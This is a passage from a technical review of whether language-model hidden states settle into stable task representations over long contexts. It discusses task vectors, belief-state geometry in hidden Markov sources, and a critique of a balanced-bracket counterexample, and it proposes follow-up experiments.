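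They also recorded the context length at which distances between the averages best matched distances in the layout. On the grids, with the walk in the model's own turn, this length ranged from 100 to 1,550 words. A curve that has levelled off can peak anywhere by chance, so an early best length alone doesn't prove that the match later declined. For OLMo on the 16-word line, the best length was 150 words with the walk in the model's turn and 1,400 with it in the user's message, so the prompt format can also change when the layout is clearest.

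Such a collapse doesn't strictly contradict long-context stability, which allows the cell means to drift as long as individual states stay close to them. But it is a problem for task vectors, whose definition requires the average state to approach a limit. A vector extracted after 150 steps could differ from one extracted after 1,500.

Lepori and colleagues mainly asked whether the models could use the layout. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when they could continue the walk directly. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few intervening tokens, even though their hidden states represented the layout just as well.

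A second test followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. The models reached about 40 per cent accuracy at best on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The hidden states also represented the layout less accurately when the same words appeared in the examples than when they appeared in the walk. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better on lines but still poorly on grids.

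These failures concern how the model uses a representation more than whether the representation converges. But they show that even when a layout appears in the averages during the walk, the same information may be absent or have no effect a few dozen tokens later.

### A usable task representation at only a few tokens

The word-task and persona studies both took hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also looked at other positions. It tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 simple tasks, with "Q:" before each query and "A:" before each answer.

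At each formatting token, they tested whether a linear decoder could identify the task from the hidden state, and whether inserting that state at the same token of a prompt with no examples would make the model perform the task. Once the prompt contained a full example, the decoder was almost perfect at every formatting token. It remained accurate on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, so it was not just relying on words typical of each task. But inserting the state usually worked only at the colon after "A". At the other tokens, it restored almost no accuracy on most tasks.

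Even at that colon, the state did not always contain enough information to perform the task well. On 12 of the 14 tasks, states from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy. The exceptions were two counting tasks. One was to count the colours in a list of three words. The models improved at both tasks with more examples, but inserting the state from a 32-example prompt recovered less than half of that accuracy.

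The effect also faded over longer outputs. In one combined task, the model had to give the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product, so the answer to "opponent, iDisk" was "ally, Apple". Inserting the state from the colon typically enabled only the first part. For the second part, Li and colleagues had to insert a state from the comma between the two answers. This restored 20 to 46 per cent of the outputs that immediately followed, depending on the model, whereas inserting the colon's state at the comma restored less than 1 per cent.

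This counts against the idea that every position holds the same complete, usable summary of the task. If it did, a state from the "Q" should work about as well as one from the colon, and one state should be enough for both parts of a combined task. The evidence is still consistent with long-context stability, which allows the state to be a different function of the task for each current token. For example, the state at "Q" could settle on a weak signal of which task it is, while the state at the colon settles on a representation the model can use to perform it.

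Additivity is harder to reconcile with these results, since it requires the same task vector at every token. But inserting a whole state also inserts its token part, which would be wrong if the state came from a different kind of token. An experimenter could test additivity directly by subtracting the average state for each token and transferring only the task part.

Li and colleagues also come close to measuring convergence. As the number of examples grew, the variance among a task's vectors generally fell in the Gemma 3 models but rose in some Qwen3 models. The vectors also became shorter in Gemma 3 and longer in those Qwen3 models. Because variance scales with squared length, the vectors' scatter relative to their length may have changed much less than the variance did, and could even have moved in the opposite direction.

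### Straighter paths through the hidden states

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the hidden state of Gemma 2 27B, without instruction tuning, moves from one token to the next. At each token they calculated the angle between the last step and the next one, which is zero for a straight path. They averaged these angles over a short sequence and defined straightening as the average in the first layer minus the average in a later one.

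In their main experiment, the model read a random walk on a six-by-six grid of words, ending in a new five-word test walk. The test walk came either within the first 64 tokens or near the end of a 1,024-token context. They also built a harder version from a hidden four-by-four grid, in which each place could produce any of four related words. For some pairs of neighbouring places, they left certain word-to-word transitions out of the context and used them only in the test.

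The table shows how straightening in layers 15 to 25 changed with more context, in standard deviations. For the riddles, it compares prompts with no solved examples and prompts with eight.

| Text | Change in straightening |
|---|---|
| Grid of words | +0.75 |
| Hidden grid | +1.16 |
| Hidden grid, transitions absent from the context | +0.6 |
| Riddles: question | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Riddles: list of choices | +1.8 |
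| Riddles: answer | −1.0 |

Straightness is measured across positions in one text, but it also bears on long-context stability, which compares different texts at one position. If the hidden states had settled on a fixed vector for each combination of grid and word, a given test walk would follow the same path wherever it appeared, and its straightness would stop changing. Straightness instead kept rising over five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, so even the average hidden states in this task seem to have still been changing after several hundred tokens.

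The result for absent transitions also limits how much induction can explain. A rule that copies exact pairs of words can't predict a pair that has never appeared, yet the model gave the correct neighbours higher scores than it did with a short context, though lower than for transitions it had seen. Copying based on similarity could account for part of this, since the four words at each place were similar in meaning.

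Prompts made of separate questions and answers gave a different pattern. When the model named the capitals of countries, the path through the formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter over eight examples, but the path through the answer did not change significantly. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule to a new query. Their measure does not show whether the hidden states for the answers converge, because hidden states can settle on a bent path as easily as on a straight one.

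## What if the next token depends on more than the task and the current token?

In the dice, Markov-chain and regression experiments, an ideal reader who knew the task would need only the current token to predict the next one. In most real texts, earlier tokens matter too. Even in the word-task prompts, the answer depends on the query word before the final colon. When the prediction depends on earlier tokens, a network that predicts well must end with different hidden states for texts that share a task and a current token, however long the texts are. Long-context stability as defined then fails in at least the last layer, but a weaker version may still hold.

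### Sources that depend on the last few tokens

A source has order w if, once the task is fixed, the next token depends on the last w tokens and on nothing before them:

P(s_{t+1} | z, s_1, …, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} | z, s_{t−w+1}, …, s_t)

Suppose a die's odds depend on the last two rolls. After a two and then a five, the current window is (2, 5). If the next roll is a three, the window becomes (5, 3). The odds of the next window depend only on the current one, because the current window determines the odds of the next roll. So if we treat each of the 36 possible windows as a single symbol, the source is first-order again, although only six windows can follow any given one.

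Yan and colleagues use this to extend their framework. Write W_t for the last w tokens. The natural claim is now that the remainder shrinks to zero in

h_t = μ_t(z, W_t) + ε_t

where μ_t(z, W_t) is the average hidden state over texts with the same task and the same window. The number of recent tokens held fixed in the measurement is the conditioning window. It has to stay the same as the text grows. If it covered the whole text, the remainder would be zero for any network, because a hidden state is always a deterministic function of all the tokens so far.

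#### The sweep to order 10

Yan and colleagues trained their six-layer network on sources of order 1 to 5 with eight symbols, and of order 1 to 10 with two symbols. The table below gives the residual variance ratio after the fourth layer, at the last of 192 positions, when the training mixture had three major and 64 minor tasks.

| Symbols | Order | Windows per task | Current token held fixed | Last w tokens held fixed |
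|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 0.664 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 3 | 512 | 0.794 | 0.059 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,096 | 0.780 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 5 | 32,768 | 0.773 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.478 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 0.653 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 7 | 128 | 0.831 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.899 | 0.081 |

Holding only the current token fixed leaves as much as 90 per cent of the variance unexplained. Holding fixed a window of tokens that matches the order leaves between 2 and 18 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that the failure at higher orders comes mainly from conditioning on a single token.

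#### Too few texts for too many windows

The lowest ratios in the last column come from the sources with the most windows, which is a reason to doubt them. A group with one state has no scatter, because the state is its own mean, and a group of two shows half the true scatter on average.

The main experiments used 1,024 texts per task. If these were spread over 32,768 equally likely windows, about 990 windows would have one text and about 16 would have two. Since every group has equal weight, the measured ratio would be less than 1 per cent of the true one. Even a hidden state unrelated to the window would appear to depend on it almost completely.

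Yan and colleagues describe no correction for small groups and do not state how many texts they used in the sweep. They probably used more than 1,024 per task, because they report a ratio of 0.019 at order 5, and 1,024 texts could hardly produce a ratio above 0.01. But if they used 10,000 texts per task, the true ratio would be about 0.25. The order-5 figure is therefore weak evidence that the window fixes the hidden state, and the order-4 figure has the same problem to a lesser degree. For two symbols and order 10, the true ratio could be about 0.09 with 10,000 texts per task or 0.35 with 1,024.

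The estimates are much more reliable for sources with up to 128 windows, since even 1,024 texts would give at least eight per window on average. For these sources, the matched window leaves a ratio of 0.13 to 0.18, compared with 0.48 to 0.83 for the current token. The first-order networks trained with 64 minor tasks had ratios of 0.16 and 0.18, so at these orders the matched window restores the first-order result, including its sizeable remainder.

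A simple control would be to group the states by five consecutive tokens from much earlier in the text. This gives the same number of groups, so if the ratio is just as low, the groups are too small. A direct measurement is also feasible. About three million sampled texts would include about 90 ending in each order-5 window, and the network would need to process only the ones ending in one of a few dozen chosen windows.

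#### Whether the state still depends on the task

A low ratio could also mean that the hidden state holds recent tokens and little else. This seems likely at orders 4 and 5 with eight symbols. In those settings, the network's predictions were about equally far from those of a reader who had memorised the tasks and those of a reader who estimates the odds by counting, even when training included only four tasks. The ratio also hardly changed between the middle of the text and the end, whereas at order 2 it fell from 0.220 to 0.130.

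Yan and colleagues say that neither kind of prediction is possible from one text at these orders. They are clearly right about counting, because a text has fewer than 200 transitions and an order-4 table has 4,096 rows. But a reader who had memorised four such tables could still tell them apart within a few dozen tokens, since each transition provides as much evidence as it does at order 1. Memorising the tables is probably harder, because four order-5 tables contain 917,504 independent probabilities, more than three quarters of the number of weights in the network's layers.

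The evidence that the task matters is better at lower orders. With eight symbols and orders 1 to 3, the weights on the task vectors stayed close to the posterior, at an average Hellinger distance of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.66 for random weights. The best layer for this comparison was the fourth at orders 1 and 2 and the fifth at order 3, which fits the idea that longer patterns take more computation to count. At higher orders, the model also switched from memorised tasks to estimates from the text with fewer minor tasks. After 100,000 training steps, it switched at roughly 360 minor tasks for order 1, 70 for order 2 and 10 for order 3.

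### Sources with an internal state that the reader never sees

Some sources have no finite order. A hidden Markov source has an internal state that changes from token to token and affects which tokens appear. The reader sees only the tokens and can at best assign a probability to each possible internal state; these probabilities are called the belief state.

Suppose a dealer has the fair die and the loaded die from the earlier example, and secretly swaps them with probability 0.1 after each roll. The task consists of both dice and the swapping rate, and the reader knows all of this from the start. The internal state is which die the dealer is holding. Let b be the probability that the next roll will use the loaded die.

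If b is 0.5 and the next roll is a six, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the loaded die produced it to 0.75. The dealer may then swap, which gives

b = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

A second six raises b to 0.80, and a three then lowers it to 0.66. b keeps changing however long the game lasts. An endless run of sixes would raise it only to 0.86, and an endless run of other faces would lower it only to 0.21. When the last roll is a six, b can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.86, whether that roll is the 20th or the 1,000th. The prediction for the next roll depends on b, so a hidden state that reflects this prediction can't converge to one vector for each task and current token.

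The general rule uses one matrix for each token. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ have entries giving the probability that the source emits token x while moving from one internal state to another, and write the belief state as a row vector η. After the reader sees x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

#### Why a longer window may not be enough

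In the dealer example, the influence of old rolls fades quickly. Suppose one reader's belief is 0.86 after a long run of sixes, and another's is 0.21 after a long run of other faces. If both then see the same ten rolls, alternating between a six and another face, their beliefs end at 0.64 and 0.62. The gap keeps shrinking with further shared rolls but never closes completely, so no finite window determines the belief exactly. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) gives a general argument that a belief built from only the most recent tokens approaches the belief built from the whole text as the window lengthens, under a condition that makes the observations informative enough about the internal state.

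The problem is sharper for other sources, such as the Even process discussed in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025). This process produces zeros and ones, with an even number of ones between any two zeros, and needs only two internal states. From state A, it either emits a zero and stays in A or emits a one and moves to B. Suppose these two options are equally likely. From B, it always emits a one and returns to A.

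A single zero tells the reader that the source is in A. From then on the reader is always certain of the internal state, but the state itself changes with every one. Now compare two texts:

- A zero followed by ten ones leaves the source in A, so the next token is a zero with probability one half.
- A zero followed by eleven ones leaves it in B, so the next token must be a one.

The last ten tokens are the same in both. For any window length, a long enough run of ones creates such a pair. Longer windows make these cases rarer but don't make the difference in the predictions fade. About 3 per cent of ten-token windows are all ones, compared with 0.1 per cent of twenty-token windows. A residual variance ratio computed with a long window could therefore be low on average even if the hidden states for these rare windows were far apart. The bracket language that Yan and colleagues built also has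 no finite order.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several such sources, and the average loss at each position approached that of an ideal reader during training. Transformers can therefore learn to predict these sources well, but we can't tell from the loss what their hidden states contain.

### Recovering the belief state from the hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started the work on hidden states and belief states in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. (The residual stream is the sequence of hidden states across layers at one position.) Their main test used a source called Mess3, which has three internal states and three tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) give its matrices in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence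 Modelling* (2026), a follow-up to the original experiment, gives one choice of parameters. With these parameters, the source stays in the same internal state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075.

After a long run of one token, an ideal reader is 99 per cent sure which of the three internal states is the current one. A single different token then changes the probabilities of the three states to about 57, 40 and 3 per cent. Each such set of probabilities, called a belief state, sums to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points from all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and it would be hard to reproduce by accident.

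Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token and recorded its 64-component hidden states after the last layer. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from each hidden state, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error fell as the transformer trained. When they randomly shuffled the belief states among the texts, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

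Their other source repeats a three-token pattern of two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The reader does not know where in the pattern the text begins. This source has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same odds for the next token. In the trained network, distances between the representations of belief states matched distances between the belief states themselves closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguishes texts that differ only in what they imply for later tokens. No single layer contained all this information, and the regression succeeded only when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector.

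#### A weaker result in natural-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried the same regression outside toy data. The language model Gemma 2 2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller, 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

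The belief state could be computed exactly from the original model, and a linear regression on the small model's best layer explained 49 per cent of its variance. But a control model, trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 41 per cent on the same test documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and at most the remaining 8 points come from learning the ring. That advantage disappeared on the part of each document before the first change of direction, as expected, because knowing the ring doesn't help until then. Each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so language models may still track stronger signals more closely.

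#### The reverse direction

These regressions show that the hidden state determines the belief state, at least approximately. A version of long-context stability requires the converse, that the belief state determines the hidden state. If a hidden state contained the belief state and also a copy of the third token, the regression would still fit perfectly, but texts with the same belief state and different third tokens would have different hidden states.

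*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The study combined five independent hidden Markov sources, three of them Mess3, so that each visible token stood for one symbol from every source. Representing a joint belief about all five internal states takes 242 dimensions. Representing a separate belief about each takes only ten, two per source, and loses no information when the sources are independent.

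The trained network's hidden states had 120 components, but about ten dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variance. Linear regression also recovered all five beliefs accurately. These results suggest that the beliefs account for most of the variation in the hidden states. They do not show whether the hidden states represent beliefs or predictions, because each belief in this experiment corresponds to exactly one set of odds for the next symbol. The main networks also read only eight tokens at a time, although the results were similar with 33 and 101.

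Middle layers may hold only an approximation of the ideal belief. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas attention combines all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues conclude that transformers perform a constrained, parallel version of partial Bayesian updating. In simple cases, the middle layers form fractals that are related to the ideal reader's but distinct from them. A hidden state in such a layer could still be a deterministic function of the ideal belief, but this isn't guaranteed, because two texts with the same ideal belief could have different approximate ones.

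### Mixtures of several generators

All of these experiments except the artificial documents used a single source throughout, so there was no task to infer. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) studies the case closest to this question, in which each text comes from one of two hidden Markov generators. The choice of generator is the latent task, and the generator's internal state keeps changing within the text.

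An ideal reader then has to track six probabilities, one for each internal state of each generator. They split into two parts:

(p_A η_A, p_B η_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the posterior probabilities of the two generators, and η_A and η_B are the reader's beliefs about the internal state given each generator. For example, if the generators are equally likely and the beliefs are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the six numbers are 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. As evidence for generator A accumulates, the last three numbers shrink towards zero and the first three approach η_A, which keeps changing with each new token.

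Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on texts from two versions of Mess3 with different parameters. Each text has 127 tokens after a start marker. Both versions use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals which one generated the text. A linear map from the hidden state after the third layer to the six probabilities reached an R² of about 0.985 on new texts, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. When they kept only texts that left little doubt about the generator, the hidden states filled fewer dimensions, and the part for the other generator shrank towards zero. Selecting late positions had a similar but noisier effect, because some long texts remain ambiguous.

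This is good evidence that uncertainty about the task can disappear while the hidden state keeps varying. A task vector can still exist in this case. In a long text from either generator, the average belief is one third for each internal state, because the three states play identical roles. If the hidden state depends linearly on the belief, the average hidden state converges to give the task vector. But most individual hidden states are far from that average, since the reader is usually fairly sure of the internal state.

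### The version that can still hold

One weaker claim covers every source in this section. It replaces the cell mean for the task and current token with an average that also depends on the belief state:

h_t = μ_t(z, s_t, η_t) + ε_t

and again requires the expected squared remainder to shrink to zero. A source of order w is a special case, because its last w tokens can serve as its internal state. The reader sees those tokens, so the belief is certain and this claim reduces to the one about windows. For a first-order source, it reduces further to long-context stability as originally defined. Any network that satisfies the original definition also satisfies this one, since an average that can depend on more information never approximates the hidden state less well.

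The claim may then become almost empty. Mess3 has infinitely many belief states, and if every text leads to a different one, the exact belief identifies the whole text and the remainder is zero for any network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines belief states more broadly, as any function of the text so far that predicts the future as well as the whole text does, so the whole text also counts as a belief state. The claim has content only if it also requires texts with nearly equal beliefs to have nearly equal hidden states.

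The source with two random bits and a third that compares them would allow a cleaner test, because it has only 36 belief states and many texts lead to each one. An experimenter could group texts by task, current token and belief, and check whether the hidden states within each group become less scattered as the texts get longer. None of these studies reports that measurement. Measuring each layer separately would also be informative, because no single layer of the trained network contained the full belief. A layer that loses part of the belief can still satisfy the weaker claim, as long as what remains depends only on the belief, the task and the current token.

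## What does the bracket-language counterexample show?

Yan and colleagues present balanced brackets scattered among random symbols as a source for which long-context stability fails. They conclude that no compact summary forms, so the trained network keeps the whole sequence of brackets it has read. Their measurements show that it keeps more than a count of open brackets. But the measurements all come from the part of the text where the task is still being revealed, and some support the weaker version of stability, in which the hidden state may also depend on a belief state.

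### A bracket string hidden in noise

A string of brackets is balanced if all its brackets can be paired, each opening bracket with a later closing one. There are five balanced strings of length 6: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`. Yan and colleagues use one of the 16,796 balanced strings of length 20 as the latent task.

To make a text, they start with 192 random digits from an alphabet of six. They select each position with probability 0.25 and write the next bracket of the string over the digit there, until the string runs out. With the shorter string `(())()`, a text might begin

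3 ( 0 5 2 4 4 ) 1 ( 0 ) 5 2 …

and continue with digits only. The digits contain no information about the string.

Until the string is complete, the next token is a bracket with probability 0.25, and each of the six digits has probability 0.125. The probability that a bracket is an opening one depends on the brackets so far. In the example, the first four brackets have all closed by the tenth token, so the next bracket must be an opening bracket. Once the string is complete, each digit has probability 1/6.

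The task here is a list of 20 symbols that each text goes through once in order, unlike a die, which is a rule that can generate text forever. Even a reader who knows the list has to count the brackets so far, and no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to recover that count, because the gaps between brackets can be any length.

### What the network keeps

The network has the same six-layer design as the one for Markov chains. To find out what its hidden states depend on, Yan and colleagues recorded the state at every bracket in texts made from 64 strings. They grouped the states either by the number of brackets still open or by the full prefix (all the brackets so far, in order), and measured how much of the variance each grouping left unexplained. The results are averages over prefixes of 7 to 18 brackets.

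| After layer | Unexplained by the open count | Unexplained by the full prefix |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Fifth | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Sixth | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Another test used a probe trained to identify the prefix from the last layer's hidden state. A linear map reduces the state's 128 components to two numbers, and a small classifier for each prefix length uses them to identify the prefix. There are 35 possible prefixes of length seven, and the probe picked the right one 98.6 per cent of the time. It was more than 95 per cent accurate at every length from two to seven.

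Yan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state "retains the prefix rather than a compact summary of it", and they think this is why stability fails.

#### The current bracket inflates the first column

The state at a bracket position also reflects the current token, the bracket just read, whose type usually can't be inferred from the number of open brackets. For example, `(()` and `()(` both leave one bracket open, but the first ends with a closing bracket and the second with an opening one. Yan and colleagues don't mention holding the current token fixed along with the count.

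If the hidden state contained only the current bracket, the open count would leave 88 per cent of the variance unexplained for strings drawn at random from all 16,796, averaged over the same prefix lengths. The full prefix would leave none, because it includes the current bracket. The first layer's figures, 84 and 2 per cent, are close to these, so that layer may hold very little of the prefix. Even the fourth layer's 58 per cent could come from a state that held only the current bracket and the open count, if the bracket accounted for about two thirds of its variance. Grouping the states by both count and current bracket would remove the ambiguity.

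The probe is much better evidence that the last layer keeps more than the open count and the current bracket. The best possible guess at the prefix from those two alone would be right about 18 per cent of the time at length 7.

But a probe shows only that the information is present. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) is a benchmark built around the distinction between information accessible in a network's activations and an abstraction the network causally uses. The prefix also takes little space to store, since a single number could hold seven brackets as binary digits, and the probe needs only two numbers. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the prefix the attention layers preserve by default.

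### The ratio near 1

The most striking result is that the residual variance ratio rises to nearly 1 at some brackets and falls to near zero at others. Yan and colleagues describe the brackets with high ratios as those "requiring long-range bracket matching". They say the ratio measures the variance left unexplained by the string z and the last three brackets, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

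The paper reports the ratio separately for each bracket, so the number of brackets read is fixed. The string and that number determine the prefix. If z is `(()())` and four brackets have appeared, they must be `(()(`. The last three brackets therefore add no information, and the leftover variance can't exceed the variance left by the prefix alone. From the seventh bracket to the eighteenth, the ratio should therefore be no higher than about 0.04.

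The ratio can still be near 1 outside that range, but at the first or twentieth bracket this would not show that the network was keeping the prefix. Every string starts with an opening bracket, so the string can't explain any of the variance at the first bracket. At the twentieth, the string is complete, and the network no longer needs to distinguish one string from another.

Alternatively, the calculation may have held only the last three brackets fixed, rather than the whole string. The ratio would then be high in the middle of the string, where many prefixes end in the same three brackets. It would be low up to the fourth bracket, because the last three brackets and the initial opening one make up the whole prefix. This fits the description of peaks and near-zero values but contradicts the stated definition. The paper doesn't make clear what the ratio conditions on, but the released code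 should. Until someone checks the code, the value near 1 can't be used as evidence against stability.

The figures for the full prefix are easier to interpret and favour the weaker version of stability. The string and the number of brackets read determine the prefix, so together they also leave at most about 2 to 4 per cent of the variance unexplained. In this source, the number of brackets read is the internal state, which a reader who has followed the text knows exactly. The hidden state at a bracket is therefore nearly a function of the task, the progress through it and the current token, but it isn't a function of the task and the current token alone.

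The texts used only eight patterns of bracket positions, so the hidden state may vary more with the spacing than was measured. The leftover share stays between 0.02 and 0.04 at every prefix length from 7 to 18, with no reported steady decline towards zero.

### The string ends before the context becomes long

The twentieth bracket arrives at token 80 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 tokens. The remaining 112 tokens or so are only background. The seventh bracket arrives at about token 28 and the eighteenth at about token 72, so the variance measurements cover a period when the reader is still learning what the string is.

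Long-context stability is defined in the limit, where the string is always complete and the ideal prediction is the same for every string. A network's hidden state could then depend only on the current digit and the fact that the string had ended. This would satisfy the definition, even though the hidden state would contain no information about the task. A hidden state that kept a trace of the finished string would also satisfy the definition, as long as the trace was the same in every text from that string.

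Yan and colleagues could use their existing network to test whether the hidden states settle. More than 99.9 per cent of texts have completed their string by token 150, so the test would group the hidden states at tokens 150 to 192 by string and current digit. Without this test, the experiment doesn't show a failure of the property as Yan and colleagues define it.

The counterexample does show a failure earlier in the text. At token 40, a text contains ten brackets on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two texts with the same string and the same current token can therefore be at different points in the string, and a network that predicts well has to give them different hidden states. Averaging hidden states at token 40 to obtain a task vector would mix states from these different points, whatever happens in the limit.

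### Is it wasteful to keep the prefix?

Whether the network needs the prefix depends on which strings it saw in training. Suppose all 16,796 were equally likely. If c brackets are open and r brackets of the string are still to come, the probability that the next bracket opens is

(r − c)(c + 2) / (2r(c + 1))

The order of the earlier brackets doesn't appear in the formula. After seven brackets, with 13 to come, the 35 prefixes fall into four groups:

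| Brackets open | Number of prefixes | Probability that the next bracket opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.26 |

An ideal reader needs to know only the group to predict the next bracket and all later ones, because prefixes in the same group have the same possible continuations, all equally likely. Progress and open count therefore determine the kind of belief state that Shai and colleagues looked for. This agrees with *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019), which notes that counting is enough to recognise balanced strings with one type of bracket. A network trained on all the strings would be keeping information it didn't need for prediction.

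Now suppose training used only two strings, `(()())` and `()()()`. The next bracket opens after the prefix `(()` but closes after `()(`. Both prefixes have three brackets with one open, so progress and open count are no longer enough to predict the next bracket.

The same thing happens with larger training sets. Take 64 random strings of length 20 and a text with 12 brackets so far, two of them still unclosed. The formula gives even odds that the next bracket opens or closes. But there is about a 90 per cent chance that only one of the 64 strings begins with those 12 brackets, and then a reader who has memorised the strings knows what comes next. Here the prefix is the right thing to keep, and the lack of a compact summary would be due to the data.

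Yan and colleagues don't state which case applies. They give 16,796 as the number of possible strings, use 64 strings in the variance measurement, and describe the probed network as trained on "K Dyck tasks" without giving K. All 35 prefixes of length 7 appear in the probe's results. A random set of 64 strings would include all 35 less than once in 500 draws, while a set of 150 would do so about half the time. If the probe used the training strings, and those were drawn at random, there were probably more than 64, but the number could still be anywhere from a couple of hundred to all 16,796. The released code should record it.

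The trained network's loss would also help show whether it uses more than progress and open count. A predictor that uses only those two gives each complete string a probability of 1/16,796, so its total loss on the 20 brackets, excluding the loss from predicting their positions, is ln 16,796, or 9.7 nats. A predictor that has memorised 64 equally likely strings has an average loss of ln 64, or 4.2 nats. A more direct test would compare the network's predictions after two prefixes with the same length, open count and last bracket. If the predictions differ in the way the training strings require, the network is using other information from the prefix. If the predictions agree but the hidden states differ, the hidden states contain information about the prefix that the predictions don't use.

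Even surplus information of this kind would fit Yan and colleagues' proposal that hidden states mix task vectors in proportion to the posterior. In the bracket language, every prefix rules out a different set of strings and so gives a different posterior. A network that represented the posterior faithfully would have to keep the prefix, even if all the strings were equally likely and counting were enough for prediction.

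### A cleaner test

A better experiment would use a bracket source that never ends, so that the network's uncertainty about the task could shrink to zero while the number of open brackets kept changing. Each text would start with no open brackets. The next bracket would always be an opening one when none were open and a closing one when five were open. Otherwise, it would be an opening one with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the task.

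The next token depends on the task and the open count. A run of `()()()` can begin at any count from 0 to 4, so a window filled with such a run doesn't reveal the count, however long the window is. The source therefore has no finite order. A reader who has followed the text from the start always knows the count. The task also becomes clear quickly. After 200 tokens, the evidence for the true task over its closest rival averages at least 11.5 nats, or odds of about 100,000 to one.

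The experimenter would train the network on texts of, say, 2,000 tokens and compare two ratios at several positions from token 200 onwards. For the first ratio, the experimenter would group hidden states by task and current bracket. In layers that hold the prediction, this ratio should stay well above zero however long the text becomes. For the second, the experimenter would group them by open count as well. This ratio should fall towards zero if the weaker version of stability holds, but would stay high if the network kept the whole prefix.

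This test needs very few groups, unlike the sweep over finite-order chains. The open count has the same parity as the position, so three tasks give only 15 groups at any position. With 5,000 texts per task, the smallest group would contain about 100 texts.

*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) already uses long bracket strings of limited depth. It trains models on strings of at most 40 tokens, with 30 types of bracket and at most five open at once, then measures how accurately they predict the matching closing bracket in strings of up to 2,560 tokens. The test proposed here would instead examine the hidden states, at lengths the network had seen in training.

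A harder variant would use two types of bracket, round and square. Counting would then not be enough, because the type and order of the open brackets would also matter. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) tested an older kind of network on this task, and its best model scored 48 per cent on short strings and 1.5 per cent on long ones. With at most five brackets open, there are only 63 possible lists of open brackets, few enough to group prefixes by. The prefixes `()[` and `[][` both leave one square bracket open, and once the task is known, the closed pairs make no difference to what follows. A network that summarised its context would give nearly the same hidden state to long texts that differed only in closed pairs, whereas one that kept the whole prefix would still give them different states.

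## Does convergence lose information that the model needs?

Unlike the bracket network, which may keep information it doesn't need, a network whose hidden states converge could lose information it needs. Suppose a long document contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with "The secret code of the river is". A second document is identical except that the code is 7350. The task is the same in both, looking up a code, and so is the final token. If the final hidden state depended only on the task and the current token, the model would predict the same digits for both documents.

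Copying and counting raise the same problem, because a model must respond to particular tokens to repeat the last digit of a long string or count its ones. A fact stated once also gets no further support as the text grows, unlike the evidence about a die, which grows with every roll.

We could define the latent task more finely and treat "the code is 4821" and "the code is 7350" as different tasks. This works for a document with one fact. But if a later question could be about any of a thousand facts, the task has to include almost the whole text, and we learn little from the claim that the hidden state becomes stable in long contexts.

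### How attention spreads out

If one token's attention logit exceeds all the others by g, the softmax gives that token a weight of

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

among n tokens. A lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only 0.015 among 10,000. Keeping the weight at 0.60 would take a lead of 9.6. The lead has to grow like ln n, which means an extra 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

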